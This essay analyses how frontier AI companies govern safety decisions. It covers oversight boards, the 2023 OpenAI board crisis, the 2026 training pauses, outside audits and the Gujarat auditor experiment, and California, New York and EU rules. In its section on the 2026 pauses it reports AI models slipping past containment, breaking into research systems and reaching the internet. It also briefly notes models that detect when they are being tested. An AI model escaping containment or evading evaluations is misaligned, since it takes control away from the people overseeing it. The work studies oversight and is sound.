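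Institutions can easily announce budgets and headcounts, but outsiders have trouble checking them. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If outsiders can't determine whether a team exists, they can hardly judge whether it has enough people.

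A company can also move staff when it is worried. After Anthropic's models escaped from test environments, the company transferred about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). A transfer that size suggests that Anthropic can find people when it needs them, but also that it had too few on that work before. The company could also move them back next year. Mengesha warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that without continuous investment, systems for spotting danger "decay into periodic check-ins".

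A procedure sets out in advance who does what, by when, and, probably most importantly, what happens if nobody decides. In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule for its most serious alarms, those indicating that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An unresolved disagreement about what the model was doing therefore leads to a pause, whereas at many companies the work would continue until the disagreement was settled.

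Outsiders can check whether a policy names the people responsible, sets deadlines and specifies what happens if nobody acts. Mengesha wants companies to publish both the thresholds that trigger a warning and the process for turning a warning into a decision, so that governments and cloud providers know what to expect in an emergency. Procedures tend to fail when nobody has practised them, or when their wording leaves room for delay, for example by saying "expected to pause" instead of requiring an automatic stop.

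Independence depends on how much the decision-maker would personally lose by stopping the work. A safety officer who owns $50 million of her company's shares loses $1 million if a delay cuts the share price by 2%, though she might stop the model anyway. Outsiders can check who owns shares, who appoints the decision-makers and who can dismiss them. But people with nothing to lose from a delay usually come from outside the company, so they know less about the models and depend on insiders for information. An independent director therefore needs to be able to speak to the testers directly.

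### From a test result to a halted release

Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds, days before a model's release, that the model can break into well-protected computer systems. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging which safeguards the model needs. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company and can only make recommendations. The company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

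If OpenAI's leadership wants to go ahead regardless, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can overrule it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of OpenAI's move toward profit, finds that the foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a model's release.

The chain looks weakest between the leadership and the foundation. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter is allowed to attend every meeting of the company's board and see the information it receives about safety decisions. But if nobody tells the board about Monday's result, he won't learn about it through that access. The foundation can halt the release on Friday only if somebody tells it about the result by Thursday.

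OpenAI now has earlier checks too. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, and that the review covers its safeguards as well as the model itself. Early reviews have a practical advantage because stopping a model gets harder as its launch approaches, when the company has already promised it to customers and planned its revenue around it.

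At Anthropic, the same result would reach the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the company's safety policy. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts write the Risk Report and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" about the risk and any release that depends on it. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the internal trust mentioned earlier, only after deciding, unless the report relies heavily on the risk from competitors.

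The officer approves models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. Few people know the company's models better or have more to lose from a long delay. Version 3.0 of the policy doesn't settle what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

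Staff can report suspected violations of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. The board must be told promptly if a report proves correct and involves a serious safety risk.

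This channel is for breaches of the policy, so if the chief executive and the officer follow every step but reach a reckless conclusion, the tester has no breach to report. But Anthropic shares the full Risk Reports with most of its staff, so a worried employee can at least see the reasoning. It also promises not to keep anyone quiet about safety with non-disparagement clauses, which bar people from criticising a company. That promise matters because OpenAI had such clauses until May 2024, when it dropped them after journalists revealed that departing staff risked losing their shares if they refused to sign.

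At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident in which its safeguards failed, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. Publishing an incident raises the chance of getting caught (q) if the company would rather keep quiet, but it doesn't stop a release.

### Trustees and directors

Anthropic's main answer to the problem of independence is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would gradually gain the right to choose a majority of the board, enough to outvote the founders. It also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This safeguard for investors may be reasonable, since nobody elected the trustees, but it is most likely to matter when a lot of money is at stake.

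The trust's power is also indirect. It can shape how Anthropic behaves over several years by choosing directors. This gives it much less influence over an imminent model release, since under version 3.0 the trustees would usually hear about the decision only after it was made.

OpenAI's arrangements have improved a good deal since 2024. The safety committee it set up that May consisted entirely of insiders. OpenAI then made it an independent board committee chaired by Kolter (*An update on our safety & security practices*). When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors may consider only the company's mission, that AI should benefit all of humanity, and not shareholders' losses when they make safety and security decisions.

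Most of the people who apply that rule also look after the shareholders' interests. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). By October 2026 exactly two of the 11 did, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements. The other nine sit on both boards, so they are supposed to consider investors when they discuss the budget but disregard them when they discuss whether to release the model that the budget depends on.

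Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, became the second independent director in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment may have been a public relations move, since OpenAI was then under heavy criticism for its safety record. Even if it was, Christiano can judge a test result without relying on management to explain it, which many independent directors can't do.

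Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance. The company therefore can't abolish the safety committee in secret, as it could if only company policy required the committee.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had already shown how little formal authority can achieve. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors controlled the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

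Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

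OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to fire Sam Altman, and most of them held no shares in the company. But they couldn't run it without its staff, who could get jobs elsewhere. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. They may have been loyal to Altman as well, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered.

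The board was also badly prepared. It gave staff and investors almost no explanation, so Altman's supporters could easily present the decision as arbitrary. Because the directors had relied on Altman for much of their information, they had little detailed evidence to show anyone.

A board may still be able to stop a dangerous model. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board reported in March 2024 that the previous board had dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. Staff who rebelled over the loss of a popular leader might have accepted a three-week delay if the board had shown them an alarming test result. Holding back a release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so a board would probably find that power easier to use. A board that can only dismiss the chief executive will hesitate to act over a single model.

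The underlying problem remains, because staff who own shares would have far more to lose than they did in 2023 if OpenAI's foundation halted a valuable release today. The foundation could now cite its agreements with two attorneys general, which the old board could not, but nobody knows whether that would be enough for the halt to hold.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, a day after the failure of an internal service the models had been misusing.

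OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart.

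On 7 August, OpenAI gave a second warning, about a different model. It said it could not rule out that Astra, which it was preparing for release, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it was doing so. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader pause, mostly of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It paused again in September.

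| | Announced 18 August | 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | A model in training reached the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, the largest planned run, and many research tasks involving Astra | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
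| How long | Two weeks for the models meant for release, with no end date for the largest run | Eleven days |
| What carried on | Smaller training runs and evaluations | ChatGPT and the company's other products |
| What changed | Stronger isolation of risky work, and monitoring of far more of it | Two extra barriers to the internet, and later a central system for stopping models |

OpenAI's August changes only partly worked when they were tested by the September incident, in which the model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, a great improvement on July. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill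 switch*.

If this alarm counted as one of the most serious kind, the rule from August gave staff half an hour to show that it was false or pause the run. They took about five times as long. The company had the information it needed within 20 minutes, but neither its systems nor its staff acted in time. The delay did little harm because the model was only trying to get help with a research question.

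OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September, but it didn't stop everything that day. According to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company first stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause its other work on its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September. In the report, OpenAI also admits that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It abandoned the affected run and planned to start a new one with more training against such behaviour.

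OpenAI said that before restarting, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own defences to look for others. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, reports that the company used its strongest models for these attacks and that they found more ways through. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway, the system alerts the security team and automatically stops the job.

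A central system called Control Room can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, down from two and a half hours in September. The halt no longer depends on whether each researcher has built an off switch into their own program, and the models also stop if Control Room breaks down. When people give the order, however, the 35 seconds start only after they decide to stop the model, so a team that spends two hours arguing about an alarm would gain very little from the faster switch.

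### What a short pause costs

A sceptic could reply that OpenAI gave up very little. Both pauses were short, and customers could keep using its products throughout. Astra was on sale by 11 September, about five weeks after OpenAI first warned about it. OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. OpenAI may therefore have welcomed any chips that a pause in training freed for customers.

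Pausing probably also helped OpenAI politically, since it was facing a Senate investigation and calls from lawmakers to slow down. The September announcement came only hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A company in that position might pause to calm the public even if it did not intend to accept a long delay.

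OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It hasn't given a figure, but the claim is plausible, since hundreds of expensive researchers could not do their normal work and the largest planned training run had no start date. In late September OpenAI also decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Holding back a finished product costs more than delaying an experiment, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much.

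Even so, the sceptic is mostly right about motivation. An 11-day pause reveals little about whether OpenAI would accept one lasting a year. The pauses are much better evidence of whether OpenAI is able to stop, just as a fire drill tests a hotel's alarms and exits. In September, OpenAI found out that its automatic shutdown did not work when a model sought help with a question, a far less harmful incident than an attack on a hospital.

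Practice at pausing can also make a promise to pause easier to keep. Suppose a pause costs a company $40 million a day, and breaking its promise carries an expected penalty (q × P) of $350 million. If checking and restarting its systems takes 14 days, pausing costs $560 million, and the company does better by breaking its promise. If experience cuts this to six days, pausing costs $240 million, which is less than the same penalty. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, so this kind of saving could matter.

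But OpenAI itself decided on both pauses. Outsiders now know that its management can stop the work when it wants to, which they couldn't be sure of a year earlier, but they still don't know whether Kolter's committee or the foundation could stop it if management wanted to continue. Because the White House accord requires board committees, the same uncertainty will apply to other companies. Much better evidence would be a case in which a safety committee blocked a release that the chief executive wanted, explained why, and was still in place a month later.

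## Outside audits

An external audit gives an outside body access to an institution's internal records, so that it can examine whether the institution does what it says and report to people who can't look for themselves. For example, Zico Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever asked OpenAI to delay a release, but an auditor who could read the committee's minutes would soon know.

An outside expert can test whether a model can break into computer systems, while an auditor can check whether the company that built it tests every model and what it does when one fails. An auditor can also check whether OpenAI really pauses a run when staff can't explain an alarm within 30 minutes.

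### How an audit makes a promise more believable

An audit works mainly by raising q, the chance of getting caught. In the earlier example, a company would gain $500 million by breaking a promise and lose $2 billion if caught, so it had reason to keep the promise only if q was above 25%. Without an audit, q might be only 10%.

Now suppose the company has an outside auditor. There is a 60% chance that the auditor gets to examine the records that would show the breach, a 75% chance that it understands them, and a 60% chance that it then reports the breach plainly. Together, these give a 27% chance that the audit exposes the company. There is also a 10% chance that the news gets out some other way, so the overall chance of getting caught is about 34% (1 − 0.9 × 0.73). The expected penalty is now nearly $700 million, and the company does better by keeping its promise.

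But if the auditor fears losing a client, it might report the breach plainly only 20% of the time. The audit would then expose the company 9% of the time, and the overall chance of getting caught would be about 18%. The company would again do better by breaking its promise, and it could still tell everyone it had an outside auditor.

Audits can also find unintentional failures. If the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers was an oversight, no penalty would have deterred it, but an auditor who compared the company's promises with its traffic logs might have noticed the gap in the first month.

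### Where audits go wrong

The company being audited usually chooses the auditor and pays its fee, even though others rely on the report. An auditor that often finds problems will therefore get less work. Other conflicts are harder to see. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that an audit firm may have helped design the controls it is examining, in which case a bad report would also criticize its own work.

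An auditor also needs access to the right evidence. AI companies can weaken an audit by requiring advance notice, which gives them time to fix or hide problems, or by restricting what the auditor may examine. An audit that covered only OpenAI's public products would have missed the research model behind the July break-in. Companies have good reasons for some limits, because their systems hold trade secrets and customers' private conversations. An auditor can help protect this information by working on the company's premises and computers, as long as the auditor decides which records to open.

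An auditor also has to compare the findings with some standard. If that standard is the company's own policy, the company can pass by writing an easy one. An auditor applying the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy would have objected if the company trained a model without the required safeguards, but under version 3.0 the auditor would often have no grounds to object. An audit against a company's own policy is still useful for judging whether the company keeps its promises, but it can't show whether those promises were worth making.

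A company might publish the whole audit report, a summary, a certificate or nothing. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Publishing the full report is sometimes unwise, since a detailed account of how to get past a model's weapons filters would help the people the filters are meant to stop. The auditor could instead publish the fault's severity and the deadline for fixing it, and leave out the method.

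Finally, a bad finding must have consequences. If the only consequence is a difficult meeting, the audit has raised the probability of detection (q), but the penalty (P) is close to zero, so the expected penalty hardly changes. An auditor who reports only to the company's directors depends on their willingness to act. Directors who don't want to delay a launch can ask for a follow-up report and go ahead.

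### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who visited each plant three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules otherwise looked strict. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, each team needed people with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who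 filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480. A proper audit would have cost about 40,000 rupees at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Many auditors apparently saved money by skipping some measurements. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200.

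The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, and left the others under the old one. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
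- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these repeat checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

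Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where it didn't depend on the owner. So the main problem was how plants hired and paid auditors, rather than a shortage of honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Plants slightly above the limit had less reason to change, and the share of readings within it rose by less than three percentage points, an increase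 that could be due to chance.

The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but the effect on honesty is much more certain than the size of the effect on pollution.

### From chimneys to AI models

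The finding about incentives probably applies to AI, because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to factories. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar result from finance, where two credit rating agencies rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

The Gujarat case also shows that certificates, degrees and limits on repeat work are not enough to keep auditors honest if companies choose their own auditors. This matters because most current proposals for AI auditing start with auditors' qualifications.

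The repeat checks are harder to copy for AI. Two teams with the same equipment can measure the particles in a chimney and expect similar answers, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether an AI model would resist human control. AI is easier in one respect, because a stored copy of a model stays the same while the smoke from a chimney changes from hour to hour. A second team could rerun the first team's tests months later and see whether it got the same results. This would expose an auditor who invented or softened its findings, but not a bad test, since both teams would make the same mistake.

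Another difficulty is that only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few outsiders know enough to audit them. In the experiment, between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year, so no single plant mattered very much to them. Choosing randomly among three audit firms would stop an AI developer from shopping for a lenient one, but none of the three would be very independent if they all hoped to sell other services to the same six developers.

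The biggest difference is the regulator, which in the year before the trial had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits. An honest report could therefore be expensive for a plant. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to respond only if honest reports would cost them more than cleaning up. An AI auditor's report does much less to change a developer's behavior if no one can punish the developer. Even in Gujarat, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new system hardly changed that. Some of these plants thought they were exempt, and others preferred to risk the penalty.

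The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors started being paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part helped. But the researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. A government that copied only the cheapest part could easily see no benefit, because a fixed fee does little if plants can still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment does little if auditors can take bribes without anyone checking their work.

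### The White House accord

American AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and representatives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI business is part of SpaceX.

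Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of protection. The first is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. These controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone else and ensures that the company acts on their findings.

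This design is sensible because the auditor also reports to the board committee, which addresses a weakness of OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements, where directors have depended heavily on executives for information. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

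The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company has to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it has to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it should "aim to hold" a meeting of the independent board committee to review its compliance.

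The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 30 December, meet the hiring deadline, and still have no completed audit a year later. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, since the one for hiring an auditor falls a month before the one for finishing the standards. A developer that already knows its auditor's methods could write standards it expects to pass. It could also make good use of the month by asking the auditor which standards it could check.

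Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. O'Brien and Miller reported a similar gap in the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Some called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

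Compared with the Gujarat audits, the accord is closer to the old system than the new one, and lacks the old system's regulator.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed fee | Presumably the company |
| Who checks the auditor's work | The regulator, in theory | Engineering colleges, at random | No arrangement announced |
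| The standard | Legal pollution limits | Legal pollution limits | The company's internal standards |
| Who gets the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |
| After a bad finding | Possible fine, closure or loss of electricity | Possible fine, closure or loss of electricity | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

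Signing the accord is therefore weak evidence of commitment, since a company that planned to do little could sign it as easily as a careful one. How each company carries it out will be better evidence. From January, outsiders can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, describe what the auditor may see, and say whether the auditor sells it anything else. A company with a strong audit has good reason to answer.

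### Rules for the auditors

Several people in the audit business have called for rules. Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, be open about their methods, disclose conflicts of interest and have the quality of their work independently reviewed. She also supports accreditation, where an outside body certifies that an auditor is competent and impartial. Reports should state what the auditor left out as well as what it found.

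In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would also protect firms that do the work properly from competitors who undercut them. That fits what happened in Gujarat, where the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one.

These writers have a financial interest in the subject. Desai, as her article discloses, is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. The accounting firm EY also has an audit business, and its guide for company directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), recommends more active oversight of AI. Established firms tend to gain from accreditation because it keeps out cheaper rivals. An auditor is likely to know how audits fail, and a financial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, but it may influence which reforms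 these writers favour. All four measures Desai proposes would let developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's old rules did.

A more ambitious approach is to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Accountants already do something like this. For "limited assurance" they mostly ask questions and look for figures that don't make sense, then report that they noticed nothing wrong. For "reasonable assurance" they test the underlying evidence and give a positive opinion. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest involves a short audit of a particular system, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

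Levels like these would make it harder for a company to say it had been "audited" without making clear how thorough the audit was. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could see that one had let an auditor interview its staff for a week, while the other had let an auditor read its raw logs all year. The levels would also let governments require more thorough audits as the risk grows, without demanding the most intrusive audit from every small developer. But somebody would still have to check that the auditor did the work, because a level describes how thorough an audit was meant to be.

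An industry standards body could carry out outside audits. Demis Hassabis has proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The Authority writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business, while a government agency supervises it. Members' fees fund most of its work. An equivalent for AI could pay technical staff more than a government department can, and change its tests more quickly than a legislature can change a law.

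Such a body could also adopt the Gujarat reforms by collecting a fee from every developer, assigning the auditors, paying them from the common fund and sending a second team to repeat some of the tests. But with only a few developers paying for it, each would have a lot of influence. The body would also need staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people have worked for the developers or might like to. It would be weakest if membership were voluntary, because a company that received a bad report could leave. Stockbrokers can't leave their regulatory body and keep dealing with the public, because the law requires them to belong.

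Experience in finance also suggests that such reforms are usually limited. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 and created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the stock market regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Writing in 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Such a change seems to have the best evidence behind it and to meet the most resistance from industry.

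### Can auditors keep up?

Even an honest auditor may not know how to test a frontier model. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested. A favourable audit might then be worse than no audit, because customers and regulators would become less cautious.

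This is a serious problem for claims about what a model can or would do. If a developer says that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon, an auditor has no better tests than the developer and less experience with the model. But many of the most important promises are about what the company does, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, and an auditor can check those with ordinary methods. For example, an auditor with access to dated records can check whether the board committee saw the test results before the launch.

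Auditors need to test some controls as well as review the records. An auditor who read OpenAI's new monitoring rules in early September 2026 might have approved them, weeks before the automatic shutdown failed. Setting off a test alarm and timing the response could have revealed the fault before then.

Annual audits can also be too slow, because customers might use a model such as OpenAI's Astra for months before an auditor examines it. One answer is to audit more often. The American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC recently announced a service that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which auditors repeat every quarter. Another answer is to give auditors permanent access, so that they can examine a model before its release. But auditors who spend all year with the same engineers may come to share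 their views.

An auditor should refuse to give an opinion when no reliable test exists. Accountants do this by issuing a "disclaimer of opinion" when they can't get enough evidence to judge a company's accounts, and investors usually treat it as bad news. If AI auditors could do the same for a claim that a model is safe, and customers and insurers took notice, developers would have a commercial reason to pay for better tests.

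## Legal duties and joint commitments

An auditor's report matters more if somebody can punish the company for breaking a promise. Lawmakers can make that possible by setting a legal penalty. Competitors can also reduce the company's incentive to break its promise by accepting the same restraint, because the company then loses fewer customers to rivals when it holds back.

### How a published policy becomes enforceable

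Suppose a restaurant promises on its menu that the kitchen never uses nuts. If the cook ignores the promise, the owner may face nothing worse than angry customers. Now suppose the city lets each restaurant decide what its allergy policy says, but fines any restaurant that doesn't publish a policy and follow it.

California did much the same for safety frameworks in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If the developer doesn't follow its own framework, the state's attorney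 general can sue it. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

A developer can still escape a promise by rewriting it. SB 53 requires developers to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. California would therefore have punished Anthropic for ignoring its framework's promise to pause, but not for deleting the promise and explaining why.

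Developers also choose which promises to put in the enforceable document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. To know whether a promise on a company's website is enforceable, outsiders need to check which document it comes from.

The duty to comply may also encourage companies to make vague promises. A company that promises to "test for dangerous capabilities" is much harder to sue than one that promises two weeks of testing by a named outside team. Regulators can limit this by requiring detail, and New York requires slightly more than California.

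### Three sets of rules

New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of what they have promised.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced |
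| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | A summary of training content (most safety documents go to the regulator) |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who enforces the rules | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new state office | The European Commission's AI Office |
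| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

New York's new office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, large developers must pay for the office's work. The office can also write further reporting rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Officials can therefore require more detail without a new law.

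In Europe, developers can show that they meet their duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires companies with the most advanced models to write a safety framework and follow it. Signing is voluntary, but the law still applies to companies that don't sign, and Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects them to comply in another way.

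Both American laws define a serious incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, though a separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so it is arguable whether SB 53 required a report. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Near misses are often the best warning of a disaster, so it seems unwise to spare companies the paperwork of reporting them.

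### What the fines are worth

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company takes about eight minutes to earn the $1 million that California can fine it for one violation. New York's $3 million fine would take about 23 minutes.

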